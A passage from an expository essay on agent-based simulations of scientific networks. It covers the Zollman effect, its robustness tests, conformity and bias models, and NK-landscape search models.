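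The order of the ring matters. In the order A, B, C, D, the two unlucky researchers are neighbours, so D hears about both results and all four give up, as in the complete network. Removing links helps only if it separates the researchers whose misleading results would otherwise be combined. Nobody knows in advance whose results will mislead, so a sparse network can only improve the odds of separating them.

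### Which networks did best

Bala and Goyal's comparison did not show why adding the royal family was harmful, because it gives people more information but also gives five farmers far more influence than anyone else. To separate these two effects, Zollman simulated the cycle, the complete network and the wheel, with up to about a dozen researchers. The wheel is a cycle in which one member is also linked to everybody else, like a royal family of one. In the complete network, all members are equally influential.

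In each run the new treatment was better, but the researchers did not know this and started with random beliefs between 0 and 1. A run ended when everyone had abandoned the new treatment or when everyone was more than 99.99% sure that it was better. Over 10,000 runs, the cycle was the most reliable network at every size, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The wheel beat the complete network even though influence is less equal in the wheel, which suggests that additional links reduce reliability more than unequal influence does.

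The size of the gap depends on the chosen success rates. When ten researchers each run 1,000 trials per round and the two treatments have success rates of 0.501 and 0.5, the complete network finds the better treatment in about 89% of runs and the cycle in about 97%. Zollman warned against reading much into the absolute figures but found that the three networks ranked in the same order for every setting he tried. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later showed that the benefit itself is not robust across parameter values.

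These figures also apply only when the new treatment is better. When the old one is better, every network in this model eventually chooses it, and the links affect only how long that takes. If one new treatment in five is an improvement, a gain of eight percentage points in those cases averages 1.6 points across all new treatments.

Three networks are a small sample, so Zollman also simulated every possible arrangement of three to six researchers, with 10,000 runs for each. Among networks of six, density predicted reliability better than any other common measure, and denser networks were less reliable. Inequality in the number of links was not correlated with reliability, which again suggests that the royal family lowers reliability by adding links. Four of the five most reliable networks were minimally connected, meaning that removing any link would split them in two. With six researchers,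 such a network has five links out of a possible fifteen.

The only other measure that significantly improved the prediction was clustering, the extent to which a researcher's colleagues are also linked to each other. Again, lower values were better. This matters for fragmentation because modular networks are highly clustered. In the two triangles joined by a single link, A's colleagues B and C share results with each other, so all three see nearly the same evidence and are likely to be misled together. In a cycle of six, a researcher's two colleagues are not linked to each other. Zollman's results therefore favour networks that are sparse throughout over networks of close-knit groups, at least among communities this small.

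A more recent simulation, *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Testori and colleagues, 2026), modelled agents who cooperate, seek the truth and process information perfectly. Unconstrained exchange of information could still make the group's beliefs less accurate, particularly when agents tended to associate with others like themselves. This supports some limit on communication, but not one that leaves people talking mainly to those who are like them.

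### Why the network must stay connected

Zollman's advice to limit information holds only while the network remains connected, and the two triangles illustrate how harmful isolation can be. Suppose each triangle, working alone, has a 70% chance of settling on the better treatment. With no link between them, the whole community agrees on the better treatment only if both triangles find it, a 49% chance. There is a 91% chance that at least one finds it, but the scientists in the other triangle may never learn of it.

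If the triangles work separately until each has settled and only then connect, the community can get most of that 91%. A triangle that has returned to the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so it cannot mislead the triangle that is using the new treatment successfully. The successful triangle keeps producing favourable results, which eventually persuade the other to switch. Temporary isolation can therefore help in this model, but permanent isolation would keep those results from reaching the other triangle. The calculation assumes that everyone already knows exactly how well the old treatment works. If both treatments were uncertain, the triangle using the worse one could also pass on misleading results.

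### What sparse networks do with bad news

To find out why sparse networks did better, Zollman compared the complete six-researcher network with the most reliable one of the same size over 100 runs. When the new treatment gave disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed treatment in the complete network. When only one researcher was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

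The second difference is harder to explain, because only one new experiment is taking place in both networks. Zollman attributes it to the beliefs researchers have already formed. In the complete network, beliefs tend to be closer to 0.5, so one more bad result is enough to make the last supporter give up. In the sparse network, the last supporter is likely to be more confident, as D was in the ring, and can get another bad result without giving up.

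The Zollman effect is the amount by which a sparse network's reliability exceeds a dense one's. It arises because a run of bad results in a sparse network discourages only the researchers who can see it. The rest keep testing the new treatment, and if it is better, their results will tend to show this and persuade the others to resume testing it. The advantage comes entirely from which experiments the community goes on to perform. Good results also spread slowly, so the sparse network usually takes longer to reach the right answer.

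Zollman's scientists work on different treatments only because they started with different beliefs and have seen different results. If all members of a community begin by rejecting the new treatment, there is therefore no difference in treatments for limited communication to preserve.

### Stubborn researchers as a substitute for missing links

In the 2007 model, researchers know exactly how well the old treatment works and that the new one's success rate must be one of two values. Zollman published a more general version in 2010, prompted by the long neglect of a bacterial explanation for stomach ulcers. In this version, researchers know neither treatment's success rate and consider every value from 0 to 1 possible.

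A researcher's belief about each treatment is now a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates with two parameters, α and β, that work like a tally of past successes and failures. The researcher's estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β), and after s successes in n further trials the parameters become α + s and β + n − s. A researcher can still get stuck on the worse treatment. Suppose someone expects two treatments to succeed 25% and 75% of the time, when the true rates are 80% and 75%. They use the second treatment, find that it works about as well as expected, and never discover that the first is better.

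Zollman gave the two treatments true success rates of 0.5 and 0.499 and drew the starting values of α and β at random between 0 and 4. Each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round, and a community succeeded if everyone had chosen the better treatment after 10,000 rounds. The cycle again did better than the wheel, and the wheel did better than the complete network. Across all networks of up to six people, denser ones were less reliable on average. The ranking in the earlier simulations therefore does not depend on the old treatment's success rate being already known. Because a community can now abandon either treatment too early, the benefit of less communication is no longer limited to cases where the new treatment is better.

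When the starting parameters are 4 or less, the first 1,000 trials outweigh whatever a researcher believed beforehand. Larger parameters make beliefs harder to change. For example, three researchers whose α and β are both 4, both 10 and both 50, respectively, all start with an estimate of 0.5. After each sees 8 successes in 12 trials, their estimates are 0.60, 0.56 and 0.52. Zollman calls such strongly held beliefs "extreme", even if the estimate itself is moderate.

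The philosopher Karl Popper argued that science needs a limited amount of dogmatism, because researchers cannot find out what a theory is worth unless somebody defends it. Stubbornness should also help in the bandit model, because early results do harm by persuading everyone at once, and stubborn researchers are hard to persuade. Zollman tested the idea on a cycle, a wheel and a complete network of seven researchers by raising the maximum starting value of α and β.

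When the maximum was 1,000, the results changed little. At around 3,000, the three networks were almost equally reliable, though slightly less so than the best network at either end of the range. At still higher values, the order reversed and the complete network was by far the most reliable. It improved because its members no longer abandoned a treatment after a few bad rounds, while the cycle became less reliable.

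A researcher who underestimates the better treatment can take much longer to correct the mistake in a cycle than in a complete network. Suppose a researcher starts with α = 1,000 and β = 6,000 for the better treatment, and so expects it to succeed only 14% of the time. This researcher uses the other treatment and correctly learns that its success rate is 0.499. To raise the estimate for the better treatment above 0.499, the researcher needs to see about 2.5 million trials of it, all run by others. This takes about 416 rounds in a complete network where the six others all use the better treatment, and about 2,500 in a cycle where only one neighbour uses it. If three such researchers are next to each other in the cycle and the evidence reaches them from one end, each must be persuaded before the next can start to learn, so converting all three takes about 7,500 of the 10,000 rounds.

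Many of the stubborn cycle's failures therefore occur because time runs out while its members still disagree, whereas the complete network in the earlier simulations failed by agreeing too soon on the worse treatment. Disagreement that was supposed to be transient has become permanent for practical purposes. Some of these communities might eventually have reached the right answer, but Zollman counts them as failures on the grounds that 10,000 rounds of experiments is already an extreme amount.

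Zollman's result shows that combining the mechanisms Smaldino and colleagues list for prolonging diversity does not always help. Either sparse links or stubborn researchers can protect a promising option from unlucky early results, but a community with both may be unable to give up the worse option. Fewer links may thus help a field whose researchers quickly follow the latest results, but the same model favours sharing results as widely as possible when researchers are already firmly committed to their own approaches.

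## Tests of whether the simulated advantage holds up

The Zollman effect depends on the simulation's parameters as well as on how stubborn the researchers are. Zollman's original gap between the cycle and the complete network, 97% against 89%, came from treatments with success rates of 0.501 and 0.5, or one extra recovery per thousand patients. For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the 2007 model with other settings to see how much of the gap would remain.

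### Harder and easier problems

The tests compared the cycle with the complete network in communities of 4 to 100 researchers, with success rates for the better treatment from 0.501 to 0.7 and different numbers of trials per round. Each setting had at least 10,000 runs. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points at a success rate of 0.51 and disappeared at 0.525 and above, because both networks found the better treatment almost every time.

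In this model, a batch of trials counts against the new treatment if it contains more failures than successes. About half of the ten researchers start by testing the new treatment, so in the complete network every researcher sees the results of about 5,000 trials in the first round.

| Success rate of the better treatment | Chance that 1,000 trials mislead | Chance that 5,000 pooled trials mislead | Trials needed, on average, to go from 50% to 99.99% sure |
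|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | 44% | 1,150,000 |
| 0.51 | 25% | 8% | 11,500 |
| 0.525 | 5% | 0.02% | 1,800 |

At 0.501, pooling results barely makes them more reliable, but it exposes everyone to a misleading round at once. At 0.525, pooled results almost never mislead, so the community has little need for the protection of a sparse network.

Smaller batches widened the gap between the cycle and the complete network. At a success rate of 0.51, a batch of 10 trials gives misleading results 35% of the time, compared with 2% for a batch of 10,000. The community needs about the same amount of data overall, but researchers with small batches reconsider more often and on weaker evidence, so they have more chances to abandon the better treatment. Larger communities narrowed the gap. With 100 researchers at the original success rate of 0.501, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and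 the cycle in all of them, though the cycle took about a hundred times as many rounds.

The complete network never did better than the cycle in these runs, so Zollman's claim that the ranking stays the same in every setting may be true, if the cycle's advantage is sometimes too small to detect. But an advantage too small to detect in 10,000 runs does not justify keeping results from colleagues.

An early draft of the paper called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, Rosenstock and colleagues say only that their results should somewhat lower confidence in the effect, because nobody knows which settings real communities resemble. The milder conclusion is right, because the effect's absence from most of the settings they tried does not show that it is rare in science. Researchers settle easy questions quickly, so the questions that occupy a field for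 years are more likely to be hard.

A different problem for defenders of sparse networks is that mistakes do the least harm in the model's hard problems, where the treatments are difficult to tell apart because they are almost equally good. At 0.501, eight percentage points of extra reliability yield 8 more recoveries per 100,000 patients. At 0.51, the smaller gain in reliability yields fewer than 20. In real science, a question can be hard to settle even when the answer matters a great deal. Two theories of a disease might predict nearly the same results in every experiment that researchers can now perform, yet lead to very different treatments later. Extra reliability would matter much more in such a case, but the bandit model does not represent it.

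### Researchers who test the option they like less

In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) simulated eight researchers who sometimes test the option that looks worse. Each researcher works out which option has yielded more on average in the results they have seen, then uses that option with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. One option always yields 0, while the other yields 1 on average with a standard deviation of 9. The average of 50 attempts at the better option therefore falls below zero about 22% of the time.

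When the exploration rate, ε, was low, researchers in the cycle earned more on average than those in the complete network. When ε was high, the complete network did better. If all eight researchers have come to prefer the worse option, at least one of them tests the better option in 34% of rounds when ε is 0.05, and in 97% when ε is 0.35. In the complete network, everyone sees these tests. In the cycle, a researcher sees only their own results and those of two neighbours, so they see a test of the better option in 14% of rounds at the lower ε and 73% at the higher. Once exploration is common, a shared mistake doesn't last long, and extra links help to correct it.

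This reversal also depends on how hard the problem is. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with both values of ε and found that the cycle's advantage at 0.05 and the complete network's advantage at 0.35 both shrank when the better option paid more or varied less. An ε of 0.35 also wastes many trials, since researchers who have correctly identified the better option still use the worse one 35% of the time.

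Much less exploration may be enough. *The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, simulates fully connected groups of 3 to 12 researchers who share their opinions as well as their data, using Zollman's original success rates for the treatments. In some groups, members ignore each other's opinions. In others they conciliate, moving to the group's average opinion, which many philosophers consider the rational response when equally well-informed people disagree. If everyone always tests their favourite treatment, the conciliating groups are clearly less reliable, because after each round of averaging all their members have the same favourite.

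When each researcher explored in only one round out of 200 (ε = 0.005), the two kinds of group did equally well. Even at that rate, ten researchers who all prefer the same treatment carry out about 500,000 trials of the other one over the simulation's 10,000 rounds.

Justin and colleagues also tried a rule under which researchers switch only after the rival treatment has looked better for a set number of rounds. With a wait of 10 rounds, groups that ignored opinions still did better. With a wait of 50, the gap for ten-member groups was small, at 95.7% against 93.1%. Agreement thus does the most harm when it also determines what everybody tests. *Some lessons from simulations of scientific disagreements* argues that such models support at most persistence in a line of research, not in a belief.

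In *Wisdom of the Crowds vs. Groupthink*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010) found that how well many common research strategies work for one person in isolation is essentially unrelated to how well they work for a group in a network.

### Bias, criticism and the wish to fit in

The researchers in Zollman's model are all honest. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) adds a member who cannot be persuaded and who pushes the community towards a fixed conclusion, as a company might do in medical research. This member prevents the community from converging on the truth. Rosenstock and colleagues report that more connected networks do better in this model.

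One possible reason is that a complete network dilutes the biased evidence. In a ring of ten, the biased member supplies a third of the evidence that each of its two neighbours sees, compared with a tenth of what everyone sees in a complete network of the same size. The other seven members of the ring do not see the biased results directly, but the community cannot agree on the truth while those two neighbours remain misled. Holman and Bruner also examined a remedy in which researchers choose whom to trust, which can weaken the link to the biased source without cutting honest researchers off from each other.

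Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed several of Zollman's assumptions. They let a theory's success change during inquiry, let scientists criticise each other, delayed switching between theories, and had scientists treat theories as equally promising when the difference was small. They concluded that whether and how much connectedness affects a community's efficiency depends heavily on context.

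Social pressure brings back some of the advantage of sparse networks, for a different reason. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor model researchers who want to act like their neighbours. Each researcher takes the estimated success rate of an option, adds k for every neighbour who used it in the last round, and subtracts k for every neighbour who did not. The simulations used ten researchers on random networks, two options with success rates of 0.55 and 0.5, and five trials per round. Without conformity, 96% of communities agreed on the better option. When k was 0.1, everyone used the better option in only 55% of runs.

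Researchers in the cycle did much better than those in other networks. With k at 0.1, they settled on the better option 87% of the time, compared with 57% for the wheel. A researcher on the border between two camps in a cycle has one neighbour in each, so the pressures cancel out and the researcher follows the evidence.

Under social pressure, having few links can help if they are spread evenly, but it can do harm if the community consists of close-knit groups. Suppose researchers A, B and C form one triangle, D, E and F form another, and a link joins C and D. The first group uses the old treatment, and the second uses a new one that is better by 0.05. C learns this from D's results. But two of C's neighbours use the old treatment and only one uses the new, so conformity adds k to the old treatment's score and subtracts k from the new one's. C therefore switches only if 2k is less than 0.05.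 If k is 0.1, C stays with the old treatment despite knowing that it is worse, and A and B never see a trial of the new one. Weatherall and O'Connor simulated larger networks of this shape and found permanent splits in 25% to 50% of runs once conformity was strong enough.

Xi and Toyokawa (2025), in *Collective Behavior Emerging from Social Learning Strategies and Network Structures*, studied groups of 50 learners who see which options their neighbours choose but not how well those options pay. A stronger tendency to follow the majority had much the same effect as adding links, in that some groups locked on to the better option and others on to the worse one. Sparse networks reduced this risk only if the learners did not rely too heavily on each other and kept learning from their own experience. When the two options were equally variable, learners in the sparsest ring did worse than learners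 with no contact.

Results also depend on what people communicate. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) compares four arrangements for groups of ten given the same evidence: sharing the evidence, averaging beliefs, stating only whether they believed a hypothesis, and not communicating. Sharing evidence worked best when everyone interpreted it correctly. When some members were biased and the evidence was weak, sharing it could be worse than not communicating, because biased members then had more evidence to misread. Averaging beliefs worked best in that case, since the biases partly cancelled out. Exchanging yes-or-no statements generally did worse than not communicating, because early errors spread and outweighed later evidence, as in an information cascade.

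In Assaad's model, researchers receive new evidence every round whatever they believe, so abandoning an option does not stop the evidence. This probably explains much of the difference from Zollman's results. The poor performance of yes-or-no statements is a reason for researchers to also share their evidence, or at least their degree of confidence.

### Alternatives to withholding results

Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to recommend that researchers share less data exactly when good data are scarce. They suggest that researchers could keep exploring both options, or demand more evidence before rejecting one. Both remedies let everyone use all the available results.

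Zollman's example of four medical researchers shows how a higher standard of evidence can keep researchers testing a new treatment. When everyone shared their results, C and D gave up on the treatment with beliefs of 0.32 and 0.46. If they had agreed to continue until their belief fell below 0.3, both would have kept testing. In the ring, where missing links instead limited the results each researcher saw, only D continued.

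The effect of such a rule is easy to calculate for D alone. D starts with a belief of 0.66 and sees one result at a time, with the same chances of a discouraging result as before.

| D stops testing when belief falls below | Chance of ever abandoning the treatment if it is better | Average number of results before stopping if it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 45 |

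With the strictest rule, D almost never abandons a better treatment, but runs 35 extra trials when the treatment is worse. If all four researchers share everything and follow the same rule, the most optimistic is the last to stop, so the community's risk of abandoning a better treatment is roughly the same as D's. Results also reach them faster than they would in a ring.

Somebody has to carry out those extra trials, but exploration is, according to Zollman, a public good, so individuals tend to do too little of it. Suppose that a researcher loses 1 unit by testing the less promising treatment, and that everyone who sees the result gains information worth 0.3. In a complete network of eight, the test is worth 2.4 to the community, but the researcher who runs it has a net loss of 0.7. In a cycle, only three people see the result, so the test is worth 0.9, which is less than the 1 unit the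 researcher gives up. Links make exploration more valuable to the community without giving the individual more reason to do it. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that scientists left to themselves may explore too little, and that encouraging unpopular, risky research can improve the outcome.

This is a reply to anyone who expects researchers to explore voluntarily, but it is not an argument for sparse networks. Restricting communication also goes against researchers' own interests, because each would benefit from seeing more results. Either remedy therefore needs institutional support, and the choice between them depends on which is easier to arrange and does less damage.

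In comparing the options, Wu and O'Connor argue that to limit communication, a field would have to hold fewer conferences, publish more slowly or cut travel money. Scientists would resist because they want to share their work. These measures would delay the answer with no benefit if the problem turned out to be easy, and researchers might never agree if communication were limited too much.

Wu and O'Connor do see a use for temporary separation. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project each imaged the same black hole independently before comparing results, so that one team's mistake could not influence the others. But this separation kept tests of a single question independent, whereas Zollman's argument is about keeping rival options in use.

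Wu and O'Connor are wary of relying on human failings. In bandit models, mild confirmation bias (a tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes) can keep researchers testing an option long enough to judge it fairly, but stronger bias divides them into permanent camps. Nobody knows how to set the level of bias in a real community. In another model, a dominant group ignores results from a marginalised group. The marginalised researchers reach the truth more often because they see everyone's data while the dominant group keeps testing a wider range of options. Companies that read public research but keep their own results secret gain a similar advantage. Wu and O'Connor do not want to preserve either situation. They propose increasing communication by promoting the work of marginalised scholars and requiring companies to share their findings, perhaps after a delay.

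Funders would come closest to deliberate exploration by giving most of their money to the leading theory and reserving a smaller share for its rivals. Long-term grants could protect laboratories that work on unpopular approaches, and lotteries could help when reviewers disagree about which projects are promising. The whole community could then read every result, and even agree on the best theory, without everyone working on it.

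Funding exploration also has limits. Businesses fund 72% of research and development in the United States, so public funders control only part of the effort. Researchers who take on unpromising projects risk their careers and may need compensation. Doctors may not give patients a treatment they believe is worse just to keep testing it. Even so, funding exploration has a clear practical advantage over restricting communication, because a funder can support a neglected option without guessing which researchers should stay uninformed.

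### What holds across the models

The finding that transient diversity helps on hard problems has held up much better in these tests than the finding that fewer links help. Rosenstock and colleagues consider the need for transient diversity robust across the models they discuss, and Zollman reports the same pattern in bandit and landscape models. Communities that stop testing an option too early do badly whether the cause is unlucky data, averaged opinions or pressure to conform. The effect of removing links depends on how hard the problem is, how much members explore, how honest they are and the shape of the network.

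The agreement among these models is weaker support than it would be if they were independent, since many of them are variations on Bala and Goyal's and share the assumption that evidence about an option appears only when somebody tries it. The models also don't imply that more diversity is always better. Goldstone and colleagues (2023) found that intermediate amounts of exploration work best for spreading useful beliefs, so it helps to combine a feature that encourages exploration with one that discourages it. If so, close contact would suit both adventurous and stubborn researchers. The bandit models also start with a fixed list of options, so they cannot show whether separated groups would discover approaches that nobody had thought of.

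## Simulations of search among many possible approaches

In a landscape model, researchers can find approaches that nobody held at the start. In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) counts research questions, methods, skills and instruments as parts of an approach, so a laboratory that replaces one instrument moves to a neighbouring point on the landscape. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes* that bandit models have no equivalent of one hypothesis lying close to another, so researchers in those models cannot work towards a better option in small steps.

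In most landscape models, researchers make mistakes because there are too many approaches to try them all, and because a series of real improvements can end at a mediocre one. Unlucky trials, which cause mistakes in the bandit model, play no part, since a researcher who adopts an approach learns exactly how good it is. Larger samples, which removed the Zollman effect in the bandit model, therefore do not help.

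### Two peaks and three researchers

Any researcher who keeps making small improvements will reach the top of a smooth landscape, because it has only one peak. A rugged landscape has several peaks, so the researcher may reach a low one and be unable to improve without first getting worse.

Modellers usually build rugged landscapes with the NK model, which comes from theoretical biology. An approach is a string of N digits, each 0 or 1, so 20 digits give more than a million approaches. Each digit contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and the approach's quality is the average of these contributions. K is the number of other digits on which each contribution depends. If K is 0, researchers can find the best value of each digit separately, and the landscape is smooth. As K rises, changing one digit alters the contributions of others, which creates more peaks. When K is at its maximum,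 N − 1, an approach's quality is unrelated to the quality of approaches that differ from it by one digit.

Three digits are enough to show the trap. Suppose the eight possible approaches have these qualities:

| Approach | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 011 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The peaks are 000 and 111, because any single change to either makes it worse. Researcher A starts at 001, B at 110 and C at 100. If they share their results immediately and copy the best of the three approaches, B and C join A at 001. The only single change that improves on 001 leads to 000, so all three finish there, with a quality of 0.7. B started one change away from 111, the best approach overall, but switched to A's approach because it looked better at the time.

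Now suppose they work alone at first, each trying one random change per round and keeping it if it helps. B has a one in three chance each round of trying the change that leads to 111, so the chance that B has found it after five rounds is 87%. If B has found it by the time they compare approaches, A and C copy B and all three have an approach worth 0.9. They still need to meet, because A would otherwise stay at 000 forever.

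David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated larger groups of this kind in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Each agent copied its best-performing contact or, if no contact was doing better, tried changing one digit of its own approach. Agents in a complete network were ahead at first, but those in a lattice, where each saw only its nearest neighbours, ended up with better approaches.

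Lazer and Friedman also raised every quality to the eighth power, so that most approaches were mediocre and a few were very good. This keeps the approaches in the same order, so it does not affect anyone's choices. But it turns qualities of 0.9 and 0.7 into 0.43 and 0.06, which greatly increases the penalty for settling on a lower peak. The size of the lattice's advantage therefore depends partly on how the modeller scores the approaches. Even so, landscape models, unlike the bandit model, can represent a problem that is both hard and important.

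Grim and colleagues varied how well the best peak is hidden. Their hypotheses are numbers between 0 and 1, such as possible doses of a drug. A broad hump reaches a success rate of 0.85, while a spike that takes up a tenth of the range reaches 0.95. If ten researchers start at random places, there is a 65% chance that at least one starts on the spike. But that researcher may start near the bottom of the spike while others start high on the hump. Grim and colleagues call a problem more "fiendish" the more likely the best starting point is to lie off the spike.

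In the model by Grim and colleagues, researchers move halfway towards the best hypothesis among their contacts, with a small random error, so they sometimes land on the spike while heading elsewhere. The time they took to agree roughly followed the average number of steps between two members of the network. Neither that average nor the amount of clustering predicted whether anyone found the spike. These results are less tidy than Zollman's, in which density predicted reliability well. Grim and colleagues also use an easier test of success, since only one scientist has to find the spike.

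### How researchers copy

Lazer and Friedman's result depends on agents copying the best approach they can see. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) compared two copying rules in simulations with 100 agents. Each agent looked at three of its contacts and considered either the best of their approaches or, under the rule Barkoczi and Galesic call conformity, the most common one. It adopted that approach only if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried changing one digit of its own.

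On rugged landscapes, agents who copied the best did better in networks that spread information slowly, as Lazer and Friedman had found, while agents who copied the most common approach did better in networks that spread it quickly. Copying the most common approach also gave better final results than copying the best in all ten networks tested.

This happens because conformity slows the spread of new approaches, much as missing links do. If a tenth of an agent's contacts have found a superior approach, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three contacts it looks at has it, but only a 3% chance that two or more do. Under conformity, most agents therefore continue their own searches until the new approach is fairly common. In a community with both conformity and missing links, approaches spread too slowly, as they do among Zollman's stubborn researchers in a cycle.

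This seems to contradict Weatherall and O'Connor's finding that conformity made communities much less reliable, but the researchers in their model sometimes used an option they knew to be worse to fit in. In Barkoczi and Galesic's model, conformity affects only which approaches an agent considers, and the agent never accepts a worse one. On a smooth landscape, every rule leads to the peak and copying the best gets there soonest, so slowing down has no benefit.

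In more recent models, the best network also depends on what the members do. Pykälä, Dillion and Galesic (2026), in *Heterogeneous learning strategies interact with social network structure and problem complexity*, let groups with different mixtures of copying rules compete and reproduce. No single mixture was best for every network and every level of problem complexity. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) describes agents who can also work together to find solutions that neither could reach alone. Sparse networks did better when agents mostly copied, and dense networks when they mostly collaborated. Densely connected groups could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later.

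A community could therefore keep its links and change how its members use them. Wu tested a small change on landscapes with 20 digits. In one community of 100 agents, everyone copied their best-performing contact. In the other, everyone copied a random contact who was doing better than them. Agents searched alone between rounds of copying.

In the example with three researchers, suppose they copy once and then work alone for five rounds. If they all copy the best researcher, everyone moves to 001 and nobody can reach 111. If they copy anyone better than themselves, B still has only A to copy, but C can copy either A or B. C then has a 50% chance of taking up 110 just as B leaves it, and from there an 87% chance of finding 111, which raises the group's chance of success from zero to 43%.

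Wu's larger simulations showed the same pattern. The community that copied the best led early on, but the other finished higher in every setting where agents searched alone for at least one round between rounds of copying. The result was less dependable when agents copied in every round, because an agent who had taken up a modest approach often had no time to improve it before moving again. Adding links noticeably reduced the accuracy of the community that copied the best but barely changed the other's.

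Copying never leaves Wu's agents worse off, whereas the researchers in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model sometimes have to use an option they think is worse. Wu's agents do give up some immediate gain by not always copying the best, so they may be tempted to do that instead. When Wu mixed agents who copied the best with agents who did not, everyone ended with the same approach, but those who copied the best had done better along the way.

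### Mavericks, followers and a coding error

Researchers in a field may also differ in how much they want to do something new. Weisberg and Muldoon modelled this in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). Their landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 approaches, with two hills on otherwise flat ground. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, "mavericks" avoid them, and a control group ignores what others do and climbs any hill it finds. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that making a community even slightly more diverse would greatly increase its productivity.

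Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, noticed that the control group was suspiciously slow. In the 95% of runs where ten controls found both peaks, they took an average of 6,075 steps. Ten agents who walked in straight lines took 1,855 steps, and ten who wandered at random until they reached a hill, then climbed it, took 249. The wanderers had the advantage of knowing which way was uphill, but that does not explain why they were 24 times as fast as the controls.

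The program did not match its published description, in which a control on flat ground keeps walking and occasionally changes direction. In the code, it stood still 98% of the time, so it moved once in 50 rounds on average. Alexander and colleagues also found an error in the rule for followers, and concluded that these two mistakes produced most of the apparent benefit of diversity. They then tested NK landscapes, where learning from others and dividing the work helped only in particular circumstances.

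Johanna Thoma rebuilt Weisberg and Muldoon's model in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015). In the original model, agents could see and reach only neighboring approaches, and the results suggested that everyone should be a maverick. Thoma let scientists see and move further. Her "explorers" look for approaches unlike anything others are doing, and her "extractors" look for approaches similar but not identical to existing work. A mixture of the two can do better than either alone, provided scientists are flexible enough to change topic and know enough about work that differs from their own.

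Thoma's second condition counts against fragmentation, because explorers have to know where everyone else is working in order to work elsewhere, and extractors have to hear about a discovery in order to develop it. Like Kitcher's prize-seekers, these scientists divide their labour well because they communicate. Weisberg and Muldoon's original model could not have shown that missing communication links help. Grim and colleagues object that its agents learn only from those with similar approaches, so a modeller cannot vary who communicates with whom independently of which approaches they are working on.

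### Groups with a few links between them

Lazer and Friedman's lattice is sparse, whereas Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) studied modular organisations in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*. Each member answers 100 questions about the world and begins with a one in three chance of being right on each. The questions come in sets of five, and a set earns five points only if all five answers are right, so correcting a single answer usually brings no reward. On each question, a member has a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer among the contacts who score higher than they do.

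The members started in groups of seven with almost no links between groups. Fang and colleagues then redirected some of the links to random members of the organisation, keeping the total number of links the same to separate the effect of grouping from the effect of density. Final scores were highest when they moved about a tenth of the links. Moving more made the organisation faster but lowered its final score, because everyone's answers became alike too soon. The members of a complete network averaged only 36.7 points out of 100.

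Completely isolated groups scored close to zero. The probability that at least one member of a group of seven starts with all five answers in a particular set correct is about 3%, and people in this model can copy answers but not work out new ones. A group can occasionally assemble a correct set from several members' answers, but most of what it needs is in other groups. Isolation therefore does poorly partly because of how the model is set up. The 2010 version of the work, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, reports that a moderate number of links between groups remained best when the problem's complexity, the rate of change in the world and staff turnover varied.

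Clustering lowered reliability in Zollman's simulations, but those communities had at most six members, which leaves little room for groups. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, put 96 researchers in a bandit model and arranged them as Fang and colleagues had done. After 2,000 rounds, groups of 12, 16 or 24 did best, with about a tenth of the links moved. When Jonard and colleagues instead spread the links evenly, large communities did best at a density of about 0.35 and were less accurate with fewer links. The advantage of modular networks therefore extends beyond landscape models, and the advice to use as few links as possible, which came from communities of up to six researchers, does not hold for communities of about a hundred.

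### Inventions that build on each other

All these landscapes have a best approach. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) instead modelled knowledge that can keep growing. They represent possible inventions as a branching tree. The first level contains two items, A and B. A can lead to AA or AB, each of those leads to two more, and so on. An item's complexity, C, is its level in the tree, and level C has 2^C possible items.

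Derex and colleagues divided 600 people equally into 1, 5, 10 or 60 groups. In each round, the following happens:

1. Each person has a 0.5% chance of inventing something. They start from their most complex item and take one of its two branches at random.
2. Everyone copies the items of others in their group, with errors that may leave them with a simpler version.
3. Each person has a 1% chance of visiting another group for the next round, taking their items with them, before returning home.

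Complex items are harder to copy. The chance of error is 20% for each level, so a person copies an item at level C perfectly with probability 0.8^C. That is 11% at level 10 and 1.2% at level 20. If everyone in a group tries once, the chance that at least one person succeeds depends heavily on the size of the group:

| Groups | People in each | Chance that someone copies a level-10 item perfectly | Chance that someone copies a level-20 item perfectly |
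|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | almost 100% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 120 | almost 100% | 75% |
| 10 | 60 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 60 | 10 | 68% | 11% |

Small groups therefore keep losing their most advanced knowledge. If nothing offset this loss, a single large group would always be best.

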